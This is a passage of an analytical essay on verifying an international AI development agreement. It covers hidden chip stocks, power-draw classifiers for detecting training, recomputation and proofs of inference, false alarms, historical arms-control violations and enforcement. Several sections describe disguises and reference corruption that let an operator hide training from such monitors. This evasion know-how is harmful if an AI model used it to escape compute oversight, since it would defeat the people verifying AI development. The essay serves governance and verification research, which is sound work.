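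These percentages are small only because the scenario expects so many chips by 2029. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would exceed Colossus 2's current capacity and could complete the example run about 50 times over in 100 days. The plan is therefore safe only if a covert project must keep up with the frontier to be dangerous, rather than reach some fixed level of computing power. A commenter made a version of this objection, calculating that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might match the processing power of more than a million human brains. A member of the team replied that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects, which is why the plan restricts progress in algorithms and lets the open projects grow mainly by adding chips.

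The smuggling estimates give some reason to doubt the plan's range for how much computing a state could hide. Epoch AI's figures imply that smugglers moved between about 1 and 7 percent of the world's AI computing into China, and most of that span is above the plan's range. The two measures differ, because China might declare many of the smuggled chips under a deal, and the plan assumes much better enforcement than smugglers have faced. But the comparison shows how heavily the plan's range depends on its assumption of "competent American enforcement".

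*Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty". One member added that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts when AI is already speeding up its own development.

Outside critics disagree about which way the analysis errs. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its computing power, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter feared that researchers would discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case a hidden stock of chips far below the plan's estimate would be enough to build it.

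Another commenter, who preferred to dismantle the chip industry, was less worried about covert projects. They put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70 percent and noted that most AI chips may fail after about five years. The 70 percent is a guess, but wear is a serious problem for a project that needs more than a decade. Even if only 10 percent of the chips failed each year, about a third would be left after ten years. The evader would have to keep buying replacements from factories under joint inspection, and each purchase would give the verifier another chance to find the project.

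## Detecting prohibited training and deployment in declared data centers

At a declared data center, the verifier can place instruments beside the chips, but an inspector can't tell by looking at a server what it is computing. Researchers are developing two ways to find out. In physical sensing, the verifier measures a side effect of the work, usually the electricity the chips draw, and infers what kind of work they are doing. In record checking, the verifier copies the data that pass in and out of the computers, then repeats a random sample of the work to check whether the declared model produced the recorded outputs.

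### Recognizing training by its power draw

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips process some data, calculate how each weight should change, exchange the results and update the weights. In a large cluster, each cycle takes about a second, and power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results. Inference is less regular because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. Training also takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text.

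To use these differences, a verifier records the power draw for a few seconds or minutes and reduces the recording to a few dozen measurements, such as how quickly and how regularly the power fluctuates. A classifier, a program that has learned from labeled examples, then estimates how likely the recording is to show training. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the verifier investigates.

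Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Its accuracy was about 98 percent across nine chip models. It averaged about 95 percent on kinds of disguise missing from its training examples, and did better still when the hidden training ran on several chips. Against an evader who knew how an earlier version worked, it caught only 43 to 87 percent of the training.

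A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret, but it should plan for a leak. Once Rahman and Tajdari had retrained their classifier on a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, so a verifier can replace a leaked classifier with a retrained one. Even if the classifier stays secret, the inspected state could examine the sensor to see exactly what it records, which limits what any classifier could learn. It could also build a similar classifier from published research and practice evading that.

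Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". Their conclusion depends on accurate readings from the chips, but the operator controls the software that collects those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data.

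They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for changes in the weights raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. They designed that rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so the improvement is little evidence of how well they would detect training under a new disguise.

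### One meter for a whole building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examine what a verifier could learn from one meter on the power supply to a rack or building, instead of a probe on every chip. Their program tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. In simulated five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of inference. The meter needs to take only about two readings a second.

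They then simulated eight kinds of disguise, only one of which was hard for the program to detect. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the program still caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. In a small real training experiment, the same disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. The 29,000-chip project in the previous section would therefore need another 27,000 chips for the same 100 days. Those chips, with their building and equipment, would be worth roughly $1.4 billion. Meters would cost the verifier far less, so the balance strongly favors the verifier whenever the meters work.

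Watching for longer does not always help. The program caught 44 percent of the disguised runs within an hour and 75 percent within six hours, but nearly all of the runs it missed on the first day would have escaped detection indefinitely. Each simulated run had its own fixed rhythm, and at some rhythms the disguised signal looked almost exactly like inference, so successive recordings of a run were not independent chances to detect it.

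The program also detects a rhythm in power demand rather than training itself, and some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm. Batteries that smooth a data center's power demand to help the grid could hide the rhythm completely, unless the verifier put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will run, and the verifier records the chip's electric current while it does that work. A program learns the patterns in these reference recordings, and the verifier uses further recordings of the same work to set an alarm threshold. The verifier then investigates any later recording that differs from the reference patterns by more than the threshold.

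Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 chip running a small language model (168 million parameters). The permitted work consisted of idling, reading prompts and generating text. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows of prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

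The low number of false alarms is weak evidence that the program rarely raises them when the chip is in use, because the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of those 8.8 hours. The one false alarm came while it was idle, and having none in 29 minutes of text generation is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour. The detection results are also limited, because Kimpson did not adjust the disguises to beat the program and did not include the kind on which earlier classifiers performed worst.

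The main weakness is the reference. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor was in alarm 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice at once. But when the reference contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work. An honest mistake had the same effect when the recordings used to set the threshold included idling but the ones the program learned from did not. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

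This reverses the single-detection argument. An evader that corrupts the reference needs to succeed only once, during a few hours of recording, and the monitor may then miss its training for months. The verifier can concentrate its inspectors on those hours. It also needs recordings from several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days.

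A verifier can test a monitor by running some training and checking for an alarm. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training, so this test would have exposed it. But a monitor with a slightly corrupted reference can still detect ordinary training while missing disguised training, so the test has to resemble what an evader would do.

An ordinary classifier avoids this dependence on the reference but may not transfer well to a new setting. When Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp, one flagged all the permitted prompt reading as training, and the other missed every window of one hidden training run. Differences in equipment may explain part of these errors. A verifier that developed its classifier at home and installed it in a foreign data center would face the same problem.

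### Checking the records

Power readings can suggest that a chip is running inference, but not which model it is running. Cankaya proposes identifying the model by recomputation. After the network taps produce commitments to the traffic, the verifier picks some records at random. The operator enters those records, with the declared model, into sealed computers with no outside connection. The computers check the records against the commitments, repeat the computation and give the verifier only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the results matched.

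If the operator had used a different model, the results would usually not match. Because the sample can be small, repeating the work adds little to the operator's computing costs. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

Even an honest operator will not get a perfect match. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, explains that chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change the words a model outputs. A commenter on the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* worried that current prototypes tolerate errors of 1 percent, so an undeclared model could produce 1 percent of a server's output undetected.

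Another reader replied that the 1 percent applies to tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. In an honest answer of 1,000 tokens, about 10 would differ, give or take 3. If an undeclared model disagreed with the declared one on 20 percent of tokens, about 200 would differ, so checking each answer separately would expose the substitution. An evader could try making small changes within an answer, but the verifier can also measure how unlikely each unexpected token is. This reply seems right about whole answers from another model, and it leaves a much smaller channel for evasion.

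### Work that leaves no record

Chips could also do extra work that never shows up in the traffic the verifier checks. Since every operation uses energy, total energy should limit how much extra work is possible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that the limit is surprisingly loose, because the energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's operating speed. Their bound, as far as energy is concerned, is

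hidden operations ≤ [(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*D* + *E*] / *r*ₕ

where *D* is the number of declared operations, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the most and least energy each of them might use, *E* is the uncertainty about the energy used by everything else, and *r*ₕ is the least energy a hidden operation could use.

On an Nvidia A100 chip, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. If the declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity, uncertainty about its energy use leaves room for hidden work equal to 90 percent of capacity. Uncertainty about everything else adds 26 percent, for a total of 116 percent, which is possible because the chip can process a simpler number format twice as fast. A real schedule might not reach this worst case, but the researchers ran one that hid 41 percent without exceeding the energy limit.

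The bound tightens if the verifier can repeat the declared work and measure its energy use. The last column applies the bound to a data center with 100,000 chips.

| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it cannot rule out | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% of capacity | 116,000 |
| Also the energy used by the declared work when repeated | 34% | 34,000 |
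| Also that hidden work resembles two AI workloads the researchers measured | 7.1% | 7,100 |
| Also that the chips were never cold and idle | 5.9% | 5,900 |

The 29,000-chip project would still be possible under the conditions in the second row. Under those in the last row, it would take about 16 months instead of 100 days. But every row after the first also requires the verifier to know how fast the operator's chips are running, and no method for establishing this is ready to deploy. The researchers estimate that without this knowledge, the bound stays at about 100 percent.

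Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more useful to verifiers, because an evader cannot train without using it. These measurements suggest that the pattern of energy use over time is much more informative than the total. A verifier might be able to tell from a few seconds of a chip's electrical current that it is training, but still have little idea how much work it did in a month.

### Proving which model produced an answer

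Recomputation requires both sides to trust the sealed computers. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for these computers. The operator would publish a commitment to its model's weights, and each proof would show that a given answer came from those weights without revealing them.

Producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than producing the answer. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report says that researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and that proofs fast enough to keep up with frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of what it calls provable inference, which would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. Developers have their own reason to want this, because it could reveal that an insider had tampered with a deployed model.

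Random sampling makes slow proofs more practical. Suppose proving an answer takes 10,000 times as much computing as producing it. Proving 300 answers out of a million would take three times as much computing as producing all million. With a billion answers, 300 proofs would add only 0.3 percent. Catching rarer violations would require larger samples and therefore more computing.

Some existing chips can certify what software they are running, which takes much less computation. However, the verifier must trust the manufacturer and its keys, and the method gives limited protection against physical attacks and is not usually practical for the largest models. Neither kind of certificate shows that a data center ran nothing else. An operator could prove every declared answer and still train a forbidden model in the remaining time, so the verifier would also need compute accounting.

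### Approved models and forbidden purposes

An agreement might forbid certain uses as well as certain models. Cankaya's examples of forbidden uses include fraud and covert influence campaigns. Recomputation works well against an unapproved model because that model's answers don't match those of the declared one. But it wouldn't catch an operator who uses an approved model to write propaganda for a covert campaign, since the declared model did produce those answers.

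Cankaya considers misuse of approved models the hardest violation to detect. Power sensors can't reveal it, because writing propaganda and writing advertisements put much the same load on a chip. Presumably an AI system inside the sealed computers would have to read the exchange and judge what the user was trying to do. This can be hard to judge, since a request to find flaws in a program could come from its owner or from an attacker. The verifier may therefore be highly confident that only approved models ran but quite unsure whether anyone misused them.

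### Permitting only inference

Banning training and permitting only inference would simplify verification. In the forum discussion of Cankaya's design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a participant recommends verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report likewise describes proving which model is running as feasible with current methods, but leaves evidence about training to future research. A ban would also make power sensing more useful, because a meter that detects the rhythm of training cannot easily show whether the run is permitted.

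The objection is that AI development now relies heavily on inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training then strengthens whatever succeeded. These attempts, called rollouts, are inference. AI agents that write code and run experiments for researchers also use inference. A developer could therefore generate rollouts at a declared site, where inference is legal, and need a much smaller hidden site for the training itself.

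*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes to block this route with recomputation precise enough that less than 0.01 percent of a data center's output could be used to smuggle out undeclared rollouts. Its author guesses that developing algorithms that work around this limit would take at least a year, if it is possible at all, but makes no prediction for the case where AI is already speeding up research dramatically. The proposal would not stop a developer from learning from answers that an approved model had produced openly. Preventing that would require a separate rule.

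In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) objects to restricting only training runs, even if verification works. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and the unused improvements would accumulate. AI could then advance suddenly when training resumed, or another country could steal the improvements and use them first. Lifland would instead limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and this limit requires an account of everything their chips do.

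The two sides want verification for different purposes. An inference-only rule could work for an agreement meant to prevent new large models for a year or so, during which better tools might become available. It is much less suitable for one meant to slow research, because the verifier would have to distinguish a coding agent working for a customer from the same agent working on the company's next model.

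### How accurate could the accounts be?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes accounts of this kind for AI companies. A company would log the chip-hours of every job, along with details such as who started it, which model it used and whether the results fed into training. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

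Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. The scheme assumes that the logs cover all of a company's computing, that an auditor can check them, and that everyone can agree on what counts as capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define. They also recommend legal liability for false reports, which would give executives a reason to look for cheating inside their own companies.

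Two of the problems that worry them most can arise without deliberate deception. A company might use computing it does not own, or label capabilities research as something else. The logs would also leave out the text of conversations that a company has promised its customers not to keep. This gap matters less for counting chip-hours than for judging what someone used a model for.

If the 6 percent is a share of all the company's computing, the accounts could be precise enough to slow an industry but far too imprecise to rule out a single forbidden training run. A company that reported using 20 percent of its computing for capabilities research might really be using 26 percent, which would weaken a slowdown but not defeat it. For a company with a million chips, however, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough for two of the 29,000-chip projects.

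The estimate also applies to companies that answer to auditors and courts. A government helping its companies cheat could protect them from liability, so the verifier would need physical evidence that the logs were complete.

### From one chip to a hostile data center

Most of the physical evidence comes from very small systems. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one H200 chip, as did Kimpson, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight data center chips at once. The building-level results rely on simulated power data, and the researchers did not check their own model of inference against measurements. A frontier data center may run many models on tens of thousands of chips as customer demand changes by the hour. Kimpson's method would need a reference for every kind of declared work.

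A large training run might also be easier for the verifier to recognize than a small one, as long as the equipment between the chips and the meter does not smooth the signal away. A chip training alone does not exchange results with other chips, so training produces only a faint rhythm in its power draw, a change of about 0.4 percent on one A100. When 10,000 chips train together, their rhythms coincide and the combined signal grows 10,000-fold, while fluctuations that are independent across chips grow only about a hundredfold.

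A hostile operator is harder to account for than size. A state could study the sensors for years, adapt its software to them and choose when to cheat, whereas the disguises in Kimpson's tests stayed the same throughout. Cankaya's design assumes that the verifier can watch the doors and cabling continuously and inspect the equipment at random, but a state could refuse any of these after signing. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report says that certificates generated by chips inside a hostile data center would probably not be enough on their own, and that outside measurements would probably withstand some kinds of tampering better. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their building-level test on a real cluster with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

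## From an alarm to a response

The single-detection argument assumes that a verifier will recognize a detection and that the detection will lead to a response that ends the project. Good sensors don't guarantee either. When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the sensors are accurate, and governments have sometimes known about a violation for years without managing to stop it.

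### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 sites and ten of them are cheating. Its sensors correctly classify 99 percent of cheating sites and 99 percent of honest ones. They will raise about 10 alarms at the cheating sites and about 100 at the honest ones, so only 9 percent of the alarms will be real.

An alarm should leave a verifier much more confident that cheating has occurred if the verifier already had grounds for suspicion. If the chance of cheating at a site was 10 percent after an informant's report, the same alarm would raise it to 92 percent. Misplaced suspicion also makes an alarm more convincing, which is partly why American officials mistook a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya for a nuclear test.

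The number of false alarms also grows with the number of sensors. The monitor that Kimpson tested on a single chip raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. If an inspector needed ten minutes per alarm, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be working at any moment. The true number could be far higher or lower, because this estimate extrapolates to busy chips from a single false alarm on a mostly idle one.

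A verifier can avoid most of this work by pooling the alarms, because a serious violation involves thousands of chips at once. If false alarms last 30 seconds on average, about 95 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, give or take 10. A hidden training run on 3,000 chips would push the number above 3,000. The verifier could ignore single alarms and investigate only when at least 200 chips were in alarm together, which would almost never happen by chance.

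This works only if false alarms on different chips are unrelated. A software update or a new kind of customer request might change the current in thousands of chips on the same afternoon. A reference recorded in a single session, which made Kimpson's monitor unreliable on other days, could also trigger false alarms on tens of thousands of chips at once.

Evidence can also build up over time. Kimpson and colleagues divide a day of power readings from a building into 288 five-minute windows, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each. If the verifier reacted to every flagged window, it would accuse about 94 percent of honest data centers every day. Their program keeps a running score instead. For each window it calculates *p*, the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training, and multiplies the score by

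1 / (2√*p*)

The score starts at 1, and the program raises an alarm when the score passes 1,000. A window that looks more like training than 99 percent of honest ones multiplies the score by 5, so five in a row are enough. A typical honest window, with a *p* of 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7. If honest windows are independent, the chance that an honest data center's score ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

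In the simulations, three of 2,000 honest data centers set off the alarm within a day. A verifier that watched 1,000 data centers and restarted the test every morning would get one or two false alarms a day. If one of those data centers were hiding training under the most effective disguise tested, more than a third of the first day's alarms would be real, on average.

Permitted work with a rhythm like training's would worsen these results, because it could set off alarms day after day. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for interference from their own instruments. But an operator who learned what was on the list would know which rhythms the verifier ignores.

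### From an alarm to a finding

Follow-up checks can remove most of the remaining false alarms. In the example with 10,000 sites, suppose the verifier applies a second test, independent of the first and equally accurate, to the 110 or so sites that raised an alarm. Only about 11 will raise an alarm again, and 10 of them will be cheating. The chance that an alarm is real rises from 9 to 91 percent, and a third independent test would raise it to 99.9 percent.

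However, if half of the first test's false alarms came from permitted work that triggers both tests, only 16 percent of the sites that failed twice would be cheating. The second test therefore has to examine something different from the first. After a power meter raises an alarm, the verifier might recompute a sample of the recorded work, or ask the operator what the chips were doing and check the answer.

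Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without implying that anyone has broken the rules. It makes sense to treat the monitor's alarms this way because the monitor reacts to any undeclared work. It was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip ran programs unrelated to AI. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so never changed the model. An operator could set off the alarm by forgetting to declare a program.

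### "After detection—what?"

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that negotiators worried too much about detecting violations and too little about what would follow. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study, he examined how likely it was that the risk of detection would fail to deter a state that did not fear the consequences. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) revisits in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

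According to Iklé, a state may break an agreement even if it expects to be caught, because it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Other countries may not believe the accusation unless the evidence looks authoritative and impartial. Those that believe it may disagree about what to do, and public anger fades quickly. Even the injured country may value other policies more than punishing a violation it can no longer prevent.

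Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that also punish the violator. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because the violator gains if the cheating goes undetected and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". For AI, restoration would mean that the injured country resumes its own development. The cheater could still come out ahead, since a country that discovers six months of secret work by its rival may resume six months behind.

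Iklé argued that governments can deter cheating only if they are visibly ready to spend more on defense and to risk a more intense arms race. That means accepting losses of their own to impose a loss on the violator. If a potential violator doubts that they will, the loss in the deterrence condition may be close to zero, and better detection will not help much.

Roberts, writing forty years later, found that disbelief and division had both become serious problems. The Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and American accusations were less credible afterward. Roberts also says that other governments may find it easier to dispute evidence than to act on it. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed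 little interest in Iraq's. The members of a large AI agreement could divide in the same way if only a few of them felt threatened by a secret project.

### Four historical cases

These cases show how long each step can take.

| Case | Start of violation | Detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1980 | Summer 1983 | The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it |
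| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the ban took effect | Strong suspicion by 1980; an insider's account in 1989 | Russia admitted the program in 1992 |
| Secret Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | June 1991 | Iraq admitted it in July 1991, and inspectors oversaw its destruction |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea | None found | Suspicion became public in August 1998 | American inspectors found empty tunnels in May 1999 |

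The Krasnoyarsk radar was almost impossible to hide. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes a receiver building 270 feet tall, more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because radars in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defense. American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because they were nearly certain to detect it.

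The Soviet Union built the radar anyway. Former Soviet officials said that building at a lawful site farther north would have been difficult and expensive because of permafrost, and that they had expected the United States to treat the violation as a technicality. After the discovery, Soviet negotiators claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites. They later offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain. They also offered to remove the equipment but keep the buildings, and to turn the site into an international space center.

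The United States rejected every offer and refused the further commitment to the treaty that Moscow wanted. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted a "clear violation". Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but think the Soviet Union might have held out longer without Mikhail Gorbachev's change of government. They also doubt that America's allies, who were skeptical about how much the radar mattered, would have insisted for six years. The delay did limited harm because the radar was still unfinished, but in the same six years an evader could complete more than 20 100-day AI training runs.

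The Soviet biological weapons program is a worse case for the verifier. The treaty banning such weapons had no inspections, and the program grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak publicly the following March, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Western governments lacked a detailed account until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

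If each employee had had even a 0.5 percent chance of telling a foreign government, somebody would almost certainly have done so years earlier. Many employees knew only a small part of the program, and few Soviet citizens could leave the country or speak safely to foreigners. The number of people working on a secret project is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a leak when a state controls them this tightly. After the admission in 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States set up a joint process to restore compliance, but Roberts reports that doubts remained in 2001.

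Iraq hid its enrichment program for about nine years, even though some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex where IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared reactors. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting on new intelligence photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the program within two weeks. An AI verifier could not count on the conditions that made this response fast. A coalition had just defeated Iraq in a war fought for other reasons, and the UN Security Council had already given inspectors unusual powers.

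At Kumchang-ri, the alarm seems to have been false. American intelligence agencies suspected that a large excavation there would hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, either of which would have broken a 1994 agreement. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. Inspectors went in May 1999, nine months after the suspicion became public, and found unfinished tunnels unsuitable for either purpose. They could not establish what North Korea had originally intended. American officials later concluded that North Korea had been seeking uranium enrichment equipment at around the same time, so the inspection had cleared one site without establishing that the country was complying.

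None of the four cases closely fits the single-detection argument, in which one detection promptly ends a project. But we can't tell from these cases how often detection works, because historians rarely hear about projects that governments abandoned for fear of getting caught. Koch and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their study, which examines only broken agreements.

Dodge, Payne and Hochberg (2026), in *Arms Control, Allied Assurance, and Russia's War in Ukraine*, draw a harsher conclusion from Germany's rearmament after the First World War. Britain and France knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. Dodge and colleagues expect China to break an AI agreement in the same way, while American law bound American companies to it. They would prefer that the United States deny China advanced chips without an agreement.

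The Versailles case is good evidence that knowing about a violation is not enough to stop it, but it does not show that enforcement must fail. Koch and colleagues found that in three of their four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about compliance. If two governments both believed that a rival's secret AI project threatened their survival, the enforcer would have much more reason to act than Britain and France thought they had in the 1920s. Denying chips also depends on enforcement, since smuggling into China grew even after officials and reporters knew about it.

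### How early is early enough?

The IAEA has to detect the diversion of nuclear material before a state can turn it into a weapon, so it bases its "timeliness goals" on how long that would take. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could convert in days or weeks. It is three months for the plutonium in spent fuel, which a state must first extract, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

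Iraq shows why these intervals matter. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors checked that fuel only about twice a year, so Iraq could have started extracting the uranium just after one inspection and had months before the next. The Gulf War interrupted the effort.

An AI verifier could set its own goals by working backward from the shortest time a forbidden training run could take. For the 29,000-chip project described earlier, that is 100 days. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by two thirds each year, the same chips would need only 33 days after one year and 11 after two. A goal strict enough when the parties signed the agreement could soon be useless.

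The end of a training run is also much harder to reverse than the diversion of uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an evader could copy in less than half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Inspectors can find and remove diverted uranium, but after seizing a model they could not know how many copies remained. Daley writes that detection at this stage "provides information, not a warning". Interrupting a run may not be enough, because developers routinely save partly trained versions, and an evader could resume training from one of them at another site.

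The time a verifier spends confirming an alarm and deciding what to do therefore reduces its chance of stopping the project. Suppose its sensors have the same chance of detecting a 100-day run on each day, and a 90 percent chance of detecting it at some point during the run. The table shows the chance that they detect it early enough for the response to take effect before the run ends.

| Time from alarm to effective response | Chance of stopping the run |
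|---|---|
| Immediate | 90% |
| 10 days | 87% |
| 60 days | 60% |
| 90 days | 21% |

If a verifier takes 90 days to respond, raising the sensors' overall detection probability from 90 to 99 percent would increase the chance of stopping the run from 21 to 37 percent. Responding 30 days faster with the original sensors would increase it to 60 percent. Daley therefore recommends monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that the parties agree on in advance.

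Late detection still has some value. An evader needs many chips to use a model on a large scale, and other countries could try to deny the evader those chips or prepare defenses against the model. If the evader needs only a few copies, perhaps for research or cyberattacks, late detection may prevent little.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A verifier rarely has certainty, so it needs to decide how much doubt to accept before each kind of response. Let *B* be the benefit of responding to a real violation and *W* the harm of responding to an innocent party. Responding is better than waiting if the probability that the violation is real is greater than

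*W* / (*W* + *B*)

If a needless inspection does one unit of harm and a justified one prevents 99, the verifier should inspect whenever the probability is above 1 percent. If a mistaken trade penalty does as much harm as a justified one prevents, the threshold is 50 percent. If a mistaken military strike could cause 99 times as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the threshold is 99 percent. In the example with 10,000 sites, one alarm would justify an inspection, two independent positive tests would justify trade penalties, and a strike would require three.

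Additional inspections are therefore the natural first step. The Kumchang-ri case suggests that the agreement should set the deadline and terms of access in advance, so that the suspect cannot bargain over them. Parties may also be reluctant to request an inspection if doing so looks like an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of one another at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. An AI verifier could reduce this reluctance by making inspections automatic after certain kinds of alarm.

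Trade penalties do more harm to the violator, but take time to work and usually need the cooperation of several countries. Roberts cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci's view that sanctions were instrumental in persuading North Korea to make the concessions Washington wanted in the 1990s. With Iraq, several members of the Security Council wanted to return to normal trade after a few years of sanctions. Some violations have no good remedy. After Russia deployed a cruise missile that broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2017) found "no magic bullet" for bringing Russia back into compliance. The United States left the treaty two years later.

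Cutting off chips is more closely related to the violation. It would make it harder for an evader to expand a secret project or replace worn-out equipment, but it would not affect the chips already in use, so it could not stop a run that had only weeks to go. The threat also works only against a country that expects to keep receiving chips. If the United States had already denied China all advanced chips, as Dodge and colleagues recommend, it would have none left to withhold. China could not punish an American violation this way, because American companies do not depend on Chinese AI chips.

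### Threats to destroy computing power

Some strategists think that only a threat to the computers themselves would be fast and severe enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly degrading a training run or, in an extreme case, by attacking the data center. They argue that sabotage is relatively easy, and that the threat of it therefore already restrains the leading AI powers, whether or not they have an agreement.

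Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wants the United States to prepare for options including strikes, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But the other side could still retaliate in kind, and neither side could be sure how far the exchange would escalate.

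The threat of sabotage is much less useful against a hidden project. Smuggling investigations suggest that a verifier may learn that thousands of chips are missing but not where they are, and it cannot sabotage a building it has not found. A state might instead threaten its rival's declared data centers. The *AI 2040* plan centers on a mutual threat of this kind, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

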